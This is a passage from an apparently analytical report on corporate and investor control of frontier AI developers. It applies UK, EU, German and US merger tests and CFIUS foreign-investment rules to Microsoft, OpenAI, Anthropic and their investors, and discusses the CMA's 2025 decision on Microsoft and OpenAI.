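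Google was also one of seven companies that bought about $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering. The others were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Microsoft therefore owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which a regulator could miss if it examined each developer separately.

Class N stock carries no ordinary voting rights, but it can gain them when it is sold. Suppose Class F had ended and Amazon sold its whole 14.7% to one unaffiliated buyer. The shares would generally become Class A, and the buyer would have roughly 18% of the general vote if Google and the fund kept their non-voting stock. No one else might have a majority of those votes. The sale would therefore deserve a new review, even though Amazon had never been able to vote those shares.

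### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI has a shorter chain of formal control. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's public benefit corporation through Class N stock, which carries the most important rights in the company. Anthropic also has a Class N stock, but it is unrelated and has almost no votes.

Bracy and Aguilar (2026) write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation has almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". Any exceptions to its control of the board need checking in the charter, because even a narrow one might let other shareholders remove a director.

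Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition that criticises OpenAI's restructuring, but their account of the company's stock supports a finding that the Foundation has formal control. They put the Foundation's ordinary stake at 26% and point out that it could sell all of those shares and still choose the board. Microsoft held roughly 27% at the recapitalisation in October 2025, but that stake does not let it choose the board. Any shares issued since then would have diluted both holdings, so a regulator should ask for current figures, though a change of a few percentage points would not affect who picks the directors.

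The Foundation's authority over safety is harder to assess because the articles do not define a safety or security decision. Suppose the company's managers want to release a model that OpenAI's testers consider risky. The managers could treat the release date as a commercial matter, while the Foundation could treat the whole release as a safety decision. A safety regulator needs to know who would settle that disagreement, so it should ask which decisions the Foundation has made under this authority and whether the company has ever disputed one.

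#### The memorandum with California

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could object to the restructuring because his office supervises charities. In October 2025 he and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that set the conditions under which he would not object. It gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee power to require safety measures, including halting a model's release. It also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

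These terms make the memorandum as important as the charter for determining who can stop a release. A regulator should also look beyond corporate documents, because an agreement with a public authority can restrict how a controller uses its votes, and the parties can change that agreement without any shareholder selling a share. In June 2026, Fortune quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to modify the agreement, should its structure make a public offering difficult.

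OpenAI had filed initial paperwork for an offering by July, according to Bracy. A public prospectus would have to describe the rights of each class of stock, as Anthropic's did, and would be a better source on those rights than the company's announcements or its critics.

#### Whether overlapping boards weaken the Foundation's control

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its existing directors normally choose the new ones. At OpenAI, those directors are nearly the same people who govern the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics published a year after the memorandum, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, all but two of whom also sit on the company's. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the Foundation appointed on 9 September 2026. The memorandum had required one more director from outside the company's board within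 a year, and Christiano's appointment came about six weeks before that deadline.

The critics accept that OpenAI met the minimum requirement but argue that this left the requirement's purpose unmet. Nine directors owe a duty to the nonprofit's mission while sitting on the board of a company whose investors want returns. Six votes make a majority of the Foundation's 11 directors, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine to join them for the Foundation to overrule the company's board. The nine can settle any question without them. The critics also cite a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes.

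Bonta took a more favourable view when he allowed the restructuring. The California Attorney General's Office listed concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit remained in control. Bonta was judging the deal's terms before anyone could see how they would work. Bracy reports that his office has since told the critics' coalition that it is investigating OpenAI.

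The Foundation keeps its formal control despite the overlap, because it can still choose the company's directors. Many parent companies put their own directors on a subsidiary's board to make their control effective, and directors who sit on both boards know more about the company than outsiders would. But a parent company and its subsidiary usually have the same goals, whereas the Foundation exists partly to refuse what the company's investors want. To do that, nine of its directors would have to overrule a decision they might have approved the same week as directors of the company.

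A regulator can therefore name the Foundation as the party with formal control and still doubt that it is an independent check. Board minutes would be the best evidence of its independence. If the Foundation's directors have met without the company's executives and changed a release plan, the separation has some effect in practice. If they have only ratified the company board's decisions, the regulator should treat the nine shared directors as the people who exercise control, whichever board they act through.

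## Applying the merger-law tests

OpenAI's governing documents give formal control to its Foundation and very little to Microsoft. But they cannot show whether Microsoft's money, data centres and licences gave it control in practice. Competition authorities have had to decide this because their laws can treat two companies as merged even if nobody has bought a majority of the votes. Their decisions are the most detailed public attempts so far to determine who controls a frontier developer.

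### Influencing policy and determining it

The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 calls majority control a controlling interest, and a regulator can establish it by counting votes. The two levels below it, material influence and de facto control, depend on how much power a party has over a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market.

In its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI, the CMA gave a veto over proposed policies as an example of influence. De facto control requires the further power to determine policy. Take Alder, the imaginary developer from the earlier example, and its investor Birch. If Birch can veto Alder's plan to sell a chatbot through one of Birch's rivals, Birch has influence. If Birch can also make Alder sell the chatbot through Birch's cloud over the objections of Alder's managers, it has de facto control.

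The CMA rarely finds material influence where a party has less than 15% of the shares, and between 15% and 25% it normally needs other evidence. A right can count even if it is never used, such as Microsoft's right under its 2019 and 2021 agreements to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit. The CMA can also consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with the investor. This may be the most common kind of influence over an AI developer and the hardest to prove, since the investor never has to refuse anything. The most likely evidence is an internal email in which a manager drops an idea because the investor would dislike it.

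Since one party can have a controlling interest in a company while another has material influence over it, a finding that the Foundation controls OpenAI doesn't rule out a finding that Microsoft has material influence.

### When a minority stake wins the vote

The CMA considers de facto control likely when a party controls more than half of the votes that shareholders actually cast, as the holder of 35% did in the earlier example. More generally, if a shareholder holds a fraction s of all the votes and always uses them, and total turnout is a fraction t, it has s/t of the votes cast. It wins every ordinary vote if t is less than 2s. With 27% of the votes and a turnout of 50%, a shareholder has 27/50, or 54%, of the votes cast.

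Low turnout also makes it easier to block a special resolution, because blocking one takes just over 25% of the votes cast. A shareholder can do this alone when turnout (t) is less than four times its share of all voting rights (s).

| Share of all votes | Turnout below which the holder wins ordinary votes | Turnout below which the holder can block special resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 60% |
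| 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 27% | 54% | Can always block |
| 35% | 70% | Can always block |

The CMA usually estimates turnout from about three years of shareholder meetings. Routine meetings can understate turnout for a contested decision, because shareholders who ignore the reappointment of an auditor may still vote on a merger. If turnout rose from 50% to 60%, the share of votes cast by the holder of 27% would fall from 54% to 45%, and it could lose.

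The method suits listed companies with thousands of small shareholders better than it suits OpenAI. After the October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI and the Foundation about 26%. If those shares carried equal votes and the two disagreed, shareholders with little more than 1% of the company could defeat Microsoft by siding with the Foundation. Turnout also doesn't affect the choice of OpenAI's directors, because the Foundation picks them through a separate class of stock.

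### How the EU, German and US tests differ

Under the EU Merger Regulation, control is "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over a company, through rights, contracts or any other means. The European Commission looks at similar strategic decisions to the CMA but gives more weight to a veto. If two shareholders can each block the budget, they have to agree on one, so the Commission treats them as having joint control. If only one shareholder can block strategic decisions and nobody can impose them, the Commission can find that this shareholder has negative sole control.

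The EU standard for control is higher than the UK's test of material influence. A shareholder who can block only charter changes or new share issues may have material influence in the UK, while the Commission would normally treat those rights as minority investor protections. But the Commission can treat a veto over the budget as control, where the CMA would probably find only material influence.

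The Commission also accepts that economic dependence can contribute to control. Its guidance describes very important long-term supply agreements, or loans from suppliers or customers, that confer decisive influence when combined with a structural link such as a shareholding. In Sollac/BAMESA, for example, a 30% shareholder also supplied key inputs. Cloud partnerships often combine shares and supply too, but the Commission would still have to show that the supplier could decide the developer's strategy on a lasting basis, which is difficult if the developer buys compute from several companies.

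According to LexBlog, German law has a lower standard than the control that EU law requires. It covers any link that gives one company a competitively significant influence over another, and a 25% stake is enough by itself.

Section 7 of the US Clayton Act does not require control. It forbids a company to acquire "any part" of another's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The best precedent for an AI partnership is probably the Supreme Court's 1957 ruling against du Pont, a chemical company that sold paints and fabrics to General Motors and had bought about 23% of its stock some forty years earlier. The Court did not find that du Pont controlled General Motors, but ruled against du Pont because the stake had helped it win that business. The Court also held that the government could sue whenever the stake threatened competition, even decades after the purchase.

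Section 7 exempts shares that a buyer holds solely for investment and does not use to reduce competition. A cloud company that acquired consultation rights and a supply contract along with the shares would struggle to claim that exemption. Non-voting stock can also fall under Section 7, although US companies generally don't have to notify the government before they buy it.

The example of Alder shows how much these differences matter. Its founders hold 60% of the votes and, to begin with, Birch has 30%.

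| Birch's power over Alder | UK | EU | Germany | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the votes | Material influence | Probably no control | Reviewable link | Section 7 applies |
| 30%, plus a veto over the annual budget | Material influence, at a higher level | Probably joint control with the founders | Reviewable link | Section 7 applies |
| 55%, after buying out some of the founders | Controlling interest | Sole control, if the remaining holders have no strategic vetoes | Control | Section 7 applies |

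None of these answers is enough to stop a deal. The UK, the EU and Germany also require the companies or the transaction to be large enough, and in all four places the authority needs evidence of harm to competition. A regulator that used one of these definitions for AI safety would be adopting only the first step of a longer test.

### The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so in its March 2025 decision the CMA had to determine only whether that influence had risen to de facto control, the next level on the UK scale. The admission probably did Microsoft little harm, because the time limit for reviewing the 2019 deal had passed.

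The CMA used the partnership contracts, both companies' submissions and their replies to formal requests for information. It also read internal documents, especially those from November 2023 and from the negotiations that led to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023. It sorted the evidence by three possible sources of power: investment and governance, compute, and intellectual property.

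#### Investment and governance

Microsoft had little formal say in how OpenAI was run. Its vetoes were mostly ordinary investor protections, and a company wholly owned by the nonprofit managed the business. Internal documents showed that Microsoft had more influence in practice. It had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA saw instances in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy.

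The CMA weighed this against signs that OpenAI was becoming less dependent on Microsoft. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks. The nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent. In December 2023 Microsoft had gained the right to send a non-voting observer to that board, but it gave up that right in July 2024.

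OpenAI's new funding is better evidence of its independence from Microsoft than its larger board is. OpenAI could use the money to resist a threat from Microsoft to withhold funds, whereas the CMA said only that a larger board "may mean" more oversight.

#### Compute

Microsoft had been OpenAI's only supplier of compute for years while OpenAI's demand grew rapidly. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI. One of Microsoft's practices, which the published decision does not describe, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.

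That is direct evidence of influence over commercial policy, since it concerns what OpenAI could sell and to whom. It does not show that Microsoft chose OpenAI's products. Under the partnership agreements, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. A safety regulator would give this division more weight than a competition authority might, because the choice of which model to train comes before decisions about how to sell it.

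#### Intellectual property

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI kept the same rights for itself. The licence excluded some technology, including anything related to artificial general intelligence (AI that could match or exceed people at most kinds of work). Both companies could sell products based on the licensed technology, subject to several restrictions.

The CMA gives three examples of how this worked. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company seems to have built its product using OpenAI's standard developer interface instead. Around the same time, Apple approached OpenAI about adding ChatGPT features to its devices, and Microsoft was eventually content for the two to make a deal. In late 2024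 OpenAI decided not to pursue something the CMA does not name in the published text.

The failed collaboration looks most like a veto, but the public version does not explain why it failed. The Apple deal is weaker evidence of independence than Microsoft suggested, because Microsoft did not oppose it in the end. Two other examples from Microsoft's submissions are more persuasive, because OpenAI went ahead with things Microsoft had reason to dislike. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers, and in 2024 it connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's equivalent.

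The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" but lacked the ability to determine OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership as a merger, though it added that it had not found the partnership to be free of competition concerns.

#### How OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control, and that OpenAI alone decided which models to build and how to divide its resources. But in September 2024 it listed five "critical inputs" over which Microsoft had some form of power, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that power.

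The facts may have changed during those months, but OpenAI's interests had changed too. In late 2023 it had good reason to want the inquiry to end quickly. By the autumn of 2024 it was planning to restructure, and in October it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. OpenAI might therefore have welcomed the regulator's attention to Microsoft. Microsoft also had reasons to describe OpenAI as independent.

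The CMA could check both companies' accounts against documents from before the investigation, so it did not have to choose which company to believe. It appears from the published text that both companies played down the consent provisions in their contracts early in the inquiry. The CMA then contrasted their account with "numerous instances" it found in the internal documents. Other regulators should be similarly wary when both companies describe a contractual right as unimportant.

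#### The loosening of the compute terms

On 21 January 2025, about six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it would no longer be OpenAI's exclusive supplier of new compute. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new business before going elsewhere. It also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This made possible the Stargate Project, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres for OpenAI.

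The CMA wrote that it had reached its conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute, and it limited the finding to the partnership "in its current form". But it also noted that Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's developer interface, and it thought that compute gave Microsoft a high degree of influence even under the new terms.

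The decision does not show what the CMA would have concluded under the old terms. The CMA could have defended a finding of control more easily in December 2024 than in March 2025, but it would still have had to explain why OpenAI had found new investors and competed with Microsoft. Readers can infer only that the case was close enough for the compute terms to matter.

Relying on a change that the companies made during an investigation is risky because they could reverse it later. In this case they went further in the same direction when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal that October. Vaithyanathan is still right that the evidence behind the decision has changed, because the CMA never assessed Microsoft's stake in the restructured company.

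#### What the redactions hide

The companies asked the CMA to remove confidential details, and some of the missing passages are central to the argument. They include a right Microsoft held under the 2023 company agreement, the five critical inputs, much of what Microsoft did with its power over compute, and how long it would keep the right of first refusal on new capacity. The CMA also removed most of the contents of an August 2023 Microsoft strategy paper that it cited as evidence on funding and compute.

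Readers can therefore follow the CMA's reasoning but cannot check how strong the evidence was. The finding that Microsoft had influence rather than control would look lenient if Microsoft had often refused consent and OpenAI had always complied, but harsh if Microsoft had refused only once, over a minor product.

The CMA's later merger guidance lists consent rights over the sale of products and over collaborations with third parties as possible sources of material influence. It cites the intellectual-property part of the OpenAI decision as a case where the CMA considered such terms, so the passages missing from that part probably concern rights of that kind. Another regulator should ask for every consent request, including those that OpenAI withdrew before Microsoft answered.

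### What the Musk v. OpenAI trial adds

In spring 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, heard some of the same history in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Musk claims that OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft. According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft was a co-defendant because it had allegedly helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust. The claims at trial were fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of trust, so a verdict for either side would not settle who controlled OpenAI under merger law.

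The evidence is more useful than the claims. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that much of the testimony from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was about the weekend in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. The Next Web reports that nobody told Nadella about the dismissal in advance, and that he never got a clear explanation for it. He also knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The lack of notice supports the CMA's view that Microsoft did not determine OpenAI's policy, since a party in control would normally expect to hear before the chief executive was dismissed. But Nadella was defending Microsoft against a claim that it had helped to subvert the nonprofit, so it suited him to appear ignorant of the nonprofit's affairs.

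Documents from the time are better evidence. By 18 November, the day after the dismissal, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing papers for a new company for OpenAI's departing staff, according to California Insider. Musk calls the episode a "coup" that Microsoft helped engineer. Nadella said he had offered the jobs because employees were planning to leave in large numbers. The papers are consistent with both accounts, but they show that Microsoft could prepare an alternative to OpenAI within a day, which would have given it considerable bargaining power.

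Lawyers also questioned Nadella about a remark he had made during the crisis. The American Bazaar quotes him telling a magazine that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability" and was "below them, above them, around them". In court he said he had wanted to reassure customers that their products would keep working. That is plausible, and he may also have exaggerated to calm them. If the remark was accurate, Microsoft could have carried on without OpenAI. That would have strengthened its negotiating position, but it would still have needed OpenAI's agreement to get what it wanted from the company. The trial evidence therefore fits the CMA's finding that Microsoft had a high degree of influence, and gives no good reason to conclude that it had control.

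### What the other reviews decided

The CMA examined several other partnerships, and authorities in Germany and Brussels also looked at Microsoft and OpenAI. These deals failed to meet different legal conditions, though news reports tend to describe them all as cleared.

| Partnership | Authority and date | Condition that was not met | What this shows about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | CMA, May 2024 | Material influence | Microsoft's power over Mistral was below the lowest UK level |
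| Amazon–Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | UK turnover and share of supply | Nothing |
| Google–Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Material influence | Google's power over Anthropic was below the lowest UK level at that time |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | A rise from material influence to de facto control | Microsoft had a high degree of influence but not control |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | Bundeskartellamt, September 2023 | Substantial activity in Germany, or a later deepening of the link | Microsoft had competitively significant influence by 2021 at the latest |
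| Microsoft–OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | Control on a lasting basis | Microsoft did not have decisive influence |

The CMA never had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, because the deal met neither of the tests that would have allowed a review. At the time, the target company needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The result is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacks power over Anthropic. The CMA now applies a turnover threshold of £100 million, but Anthropic has grown so much since 2024 that a new deal would probably meet it.

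By contrast, the title of the Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* obscures a positive finding. The German competition authority accepted that Microsoft had gained enough influence over OpenAI to meet the influence test in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest. The deal escaped review because OpenAI did too little business in Germany at that time. OpenAI's German business was substantial by 2023, and strengthening an existing link can require a new notification, but the authority concluded that Microsoft's latest investment had not increased its influence.

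That last conclusion deserves less weight today. The Bundeskartellamt decided the case in September, according to its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* (2023). It published the summary two days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so it could not consider the episode that led the CMA to open its own inquiry. The Bundeskartellamt said it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew. It also noted that companies that work together without merging must obey the ordinary rules against anti-competitive agreements. Microsoft and OpenAI therefore couldn't escape merger review as independent companies and then coordinate as if they were one.

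The European Commission's case depended on whether Microsoft had acquired control of OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported in April that the partnership would avoid an EU investigation. In June, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. Her statement is good evidence about Microsoft's position under the EU standard in 2024, though the Commission did not publish reasoning as detailed as the CMA's.

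### Whether merger law misses a gradual build-up of power

Vaithyanathan argues that merger law was designed for single events, such as the purchase of a majority stake, while power over AI developers accumulates through minority stakes, supply contracts and access to senior people. Companies know the legal threshold and can structure their deals to stay below it. Each deal then goes through, and the same few technology companies gain links to most of the leading developers.

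The history of Microsoft and OpenAI supports part of this argument. Under UK law, an investor that moves from material influence to de facto control, and then to a controlling interest, can face a new review at each step, and the CMA can treat several transactions within two years as one. But gaining more influence within the same level does not trigger a new review. The CMA accepts that material influence can range from relatively low to just short of control, so Microsoft could go from a $1 billion investor in 2019 to a $13 billion investor with exclusive supply and licensing rights without crossing a new legal threshold.

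A lower threshold would not have solved that problem. Microsoft reached the lowest UK level of influence in 2019, and the CMA could have reviewed the deal then but chose not to because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK. The German authority also found enough influence but could not proceed because of a rule about local business. In both countries the influence test was broad enough, and the difficulty was that OpenAI became important several years after Microsoft invested.

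The usual objection to a broader test, that it would catch ordinary investment, is serious. A venture fund with 20% of a start-up, a board seat and regular calls with the founders also has some influence. If every such fund had to notify its deals, start-ups would wait longer for money and regulators would have to read thousands of filings about harmless deals. Davis Polk says the CMA already considers more than 1,000 transactions a year, and that its tests remain broad and uncertain compared with those of other countries.

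Germany's government introduced a bill in August 2026 that would extend merger review to companies that are not yet active in Germany but are likely to be, usually within two years. The deal would still have to be worth more than €400 million. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026) gives Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection as examples of what Germany's competition authority could not review. In *German Merger Control Amendments* (2026), A&O Shearman calls the change subtle but expects it to make AI partnerships easier to scrutinise.

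The Startup-Verband, Germany's start-up association, calls the new criterion too vague in its *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026). BRAK (2026), the federal chamber of lawyers, argues that companies would have to make forecasts that courts could hardly check. Jeglinski (2026) reports in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* that experts at a parliamentary hearing in October were divided over the wider reform.

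These objections are reasonable, but they concern predictions about future business, not the German test of influence, which the bill would not change. That test already sets a lower bar than the EU's. The German government says it knows of no case in which the €400 million rule, in force since 2017, prevented the sale of a start-up. It has an interest in saying so, and deals that never happened are hard to count. Still, the German system suggests that a broad test of influence can work if a high financial threshold keeps small investments out. The bill would also let companies in these cases send a short notice first, giving the authority two weeks to decide whether it needs a full filing.

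Vaithyanathan reports that Brazil's competition authority instead used a discretionary power to call in deals below the normal revenue thresholds. It ordered a review of Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection because the arrangement resembled an acquisition in substance. This approach spares most investors from filing, but they have to guess which deals the authority will choose.

The reply about ordinary investment is therefore a good argument against requiring every influential investor to notify its deals, but a weaker one against reviewing a large partnership again when its terms change. Most of the concern is about a few frontier developers, whose largest partners are easy to identify. Reviewing those partners when they gain exclusivity or a new veto would affect very few ordinary investors and would cover the growth in influence that the UK's three levels miss.

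## Applying the foreign-investment tests

Foreign-investment screening already covers some of the gradual growth in foreign investors' influence that merger law misses. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can negotiate conditions with the companies, and the President can block a deal or order an investor to sell.

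CFIUS reviews investments that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It also reviews "covered investments", which fall short of control but give the investor certain information or rights in a sensitive business. A finding of control only allows the committee to review the deal. It must then judge whether the investor's power over the company endangers national security, and it clears most of the deals it reviews.

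The committee often has to apply its control test twice. An American company counts as a foreign person if a foreigner can control it, so the committee has to find out who controls the investor before asking whether the investor can control the developer.

### Power over important matters

CFIUS defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not anyone has used that power. The definition, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, sets no minimum percentage of votes. The power can come from a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes, a board seat, a proxy, a special share, a contract, an informal agreement to act together, or "other means".

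The regulation lists ten kinds of important matter. Several are familiar from merger law, such as mergers, budgets, new lines of business and the choice of senior managers. Four others matter particularly for an AI developer:

- **Research facilities.** This covers decisions to close, move or substantially alter them. An investor that could stop a developer from moving its main laboratory abroad would have power of this kind.
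- **Significant contracts.** A developer's largest contracts are usually for compute, so a right to end one could halt its training runs.
- **Proprietary information.** The regulation covers the policies for handling it, which at a developer would include the rules on who can see model weights and training methods.
- **Staff with access to sensitive technology.** An investor that could dismiss the people who guard the weights would have power over the developer's security without touching its commercial policy.

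The list of important matters in the CFIUS definition of control would probably cover much of what releasing a model involves, though it doesn't mention release. The first item is the transfer of a company's main assets, including intangible ones, and publishing a model's weights looks like such a transfer. The list also extends to "any other similarly important matters", so a reviewer could reasonably add the decision to deploy a dangerous model. This makes the CFIUS definition a better starting point for a safety regulator than the merger tests.

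### Rights that do not count as control

Six minority investor protections do not confer control by themselves:

- preventing the sale or pledge of all or nearly all the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy or liquidation
- preventing contracts between the company and its majority investors or their affiliates
- preventing the company from guaranteeing those investors' debts and other obligations
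- buying enough new shares to keep the same percentage of the company
- preventing changes to the existing rights of the investor's own class of stock
- preventing changes to the charter that would affect any of these protections

CFIUS's rules list some investor protections that do not in themselves give an investor control, and CFIUS decides case by case whether others belong with them. The list includes a right to buy a share of a new stock issue, but not a right to block the issue, because that concerns the company's financing, one of the ten important matters in the rules' definition of control. Under EU merger law, the Commission would normally treat that veto as an ordinary protection for a minority investor.

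### The regulation's own examples

The regulation includes eight short examples, which are the clearest official guidance on how small a controlling stake can be. The investors whose control is in question are foreign unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Position | Control? |
|---|---|
| A private equity fund has 7% of the votes and can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| An investor has 9% and several vetoes, including one over dismissing senior executives | Yes |
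| An investor has 13%, one of seven board seats and only the listed minority protections | No |
| An investor has 20%, an irrevocable promise to stay passive and two of the listed protections | No |
| Five investors have 10% each, paid for their shares jointly and vote as a block | Yes, together |
| The same five have no arrangement to act together | No |
| A general partner has 2% of a partnership and decides everything, while two limited partners have 49% each | Only the general partner |
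| The limited partners can also veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards | All three |

Only the investor with 9% has control, because the investor with 20% has no power over an important decision. The veto over dismissing executives is especially relevant to AI developers. If Microsoft had been a foreign company with such a veto at OpenAI in November 2023, the board could not have dismissed Sam Altman without Microsoft's consent, and CFIUS could have treated Microsoft as controlling OpenAI whatever the size of its stake.

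The last example also allows several parties to control one company at once. A reviewer can therefore accept that founders run a developer and still find that a foreign investor controls it through vetoes. This makes the label "controller" less informative than it is in merger law. It covers both a party that can only block investments and a party that makes every decision, so a safety regulator using this test would need to record what each party can do.

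Some investors think the threshold is too low, and when the Treasury Department revised its rules, commenters argued that the definition discouraged foreign investment in American companies. The Treasury kept the definition in *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) because Congress had not told it to adopt a narrower one and because changing a well-established standard would create uncertainty. Those are good reasons to keep a rule, but they don't answer the complaint that this one deters harmless investment.

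### Covered investments

In 2018, Congress let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) review "covered investments", which include those that give a foreign investor access to a sensitive technology without any say in the company's decisions.

The legal website FindLaw reproduces the definition. The investment must be in a "TID U.S. business", an abbreviation for technology, infrastructure and data, and it must give the foreign investor at least one of these:

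- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate a director
- some part, other than by voting its shares, in important decisions about the sensitive technology, infrastructure or data

This part of the rules has no minimum stake. A non-voting board observer seat, like the one Microsoft briefly held at OpenAI, would be enough to bring an investment under review if a foreign investor held it. Investors from a few allied countries, including the UK and Canada, can qualify for an exemption from this part of the rules, but they remain subject to review if they gain control.

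Technical information counts only if it is detailed enough to help someone make the technology. In an example in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information*, a company tells an investor that it has completed a prototype but gives no technical details, which does not count. By analogy, a developer could probably tell an investor that a training run had finished, but sharing the model's architecture and training recipe would probably count if the model were a critical technology.

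#### Whether a frontier developer is a sensitive business

A developer can qualify through technology, infrastructure or data. Whether it qualifies through technology depends largely on export controls, because CFIUS takes most of its list of "critical technologies" from them. The status of model weights, the most obvious candidate, has changed repeatedly.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for the weights of the most advanced models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, explains that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce completed the formal repeal process.

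Commerce issued the repeal on 19 November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed the classification for model weights. A foreign investor that bought into a developer earlier in 2026 may therefore have unknowingly invested in a critical-technology business, so a reviewer should check which rules were in force on the date of the deal.

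Commerce also briefly imposed controls on two models. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, it disabled both models for everyone.

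The order cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. CFIUS counts technology controlled under that law as critical, so a reviewer could have argued that the order immediately made Anthropic a critical-technology business. That argument would have been open to challenge because, according to the essay, letting somebody use a model over the internet is probably not an export, though giving them access to the weights is much more likely to be one. Commerce later withdrew the order and no longer requires a licence for either model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

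Model weights therefore have no export classification of their own as of early December 2026. A developer could still qualify through other technology. OpenAI, for example, has been designing an AI chip with Broadcom, and the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips.

Personal data is probably the more dependable route to CFIUS jurisdiction. A business can qualify if it holds certain kinds of identifiable data, such as health information, on more than a million people. The developer of a popular chatbot could easily pass that number, because users tell the chatbot about their illnesses. But the data route covers fewer kinds of investor involvement. A board observer seat or a part in decisions about the data would bring a foreign investor's deal within CFIUS's powers. Access to technical information about the models would not, unless the models or something else the developer makes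 also counted as critical technology.

#### Investments through funds

A foreign investor can also invest in a developer through an American venture fund. If it is a limited partner with no control over the fund, no access to the developer's technical information and no part in the developer's decisions, its indirect stake is generally not a covered investment. This can be true even if the partner has a seat on the fund's advisory board, as in one example in the eCFR. The exemption is sensible because the partner has no power over the developer, but it means CFIUS may never learn how much foreign money is in a funding round.

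Most filings are voluntary, but a foreign investor generally has to file if the developer makes critical technology that would need a licence to export to that investor. It also has to file if a foreign government owns at least 49% of the investor and the investor is buying a "substantial interest" in a sensitive business, which eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* defines as at least 25% of the votes. At current valuations, 25% of a leading developer would cost far more than most state funds have invested in one, so the government-ownership rule will rarely apply.

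### The limits of the 10% rule

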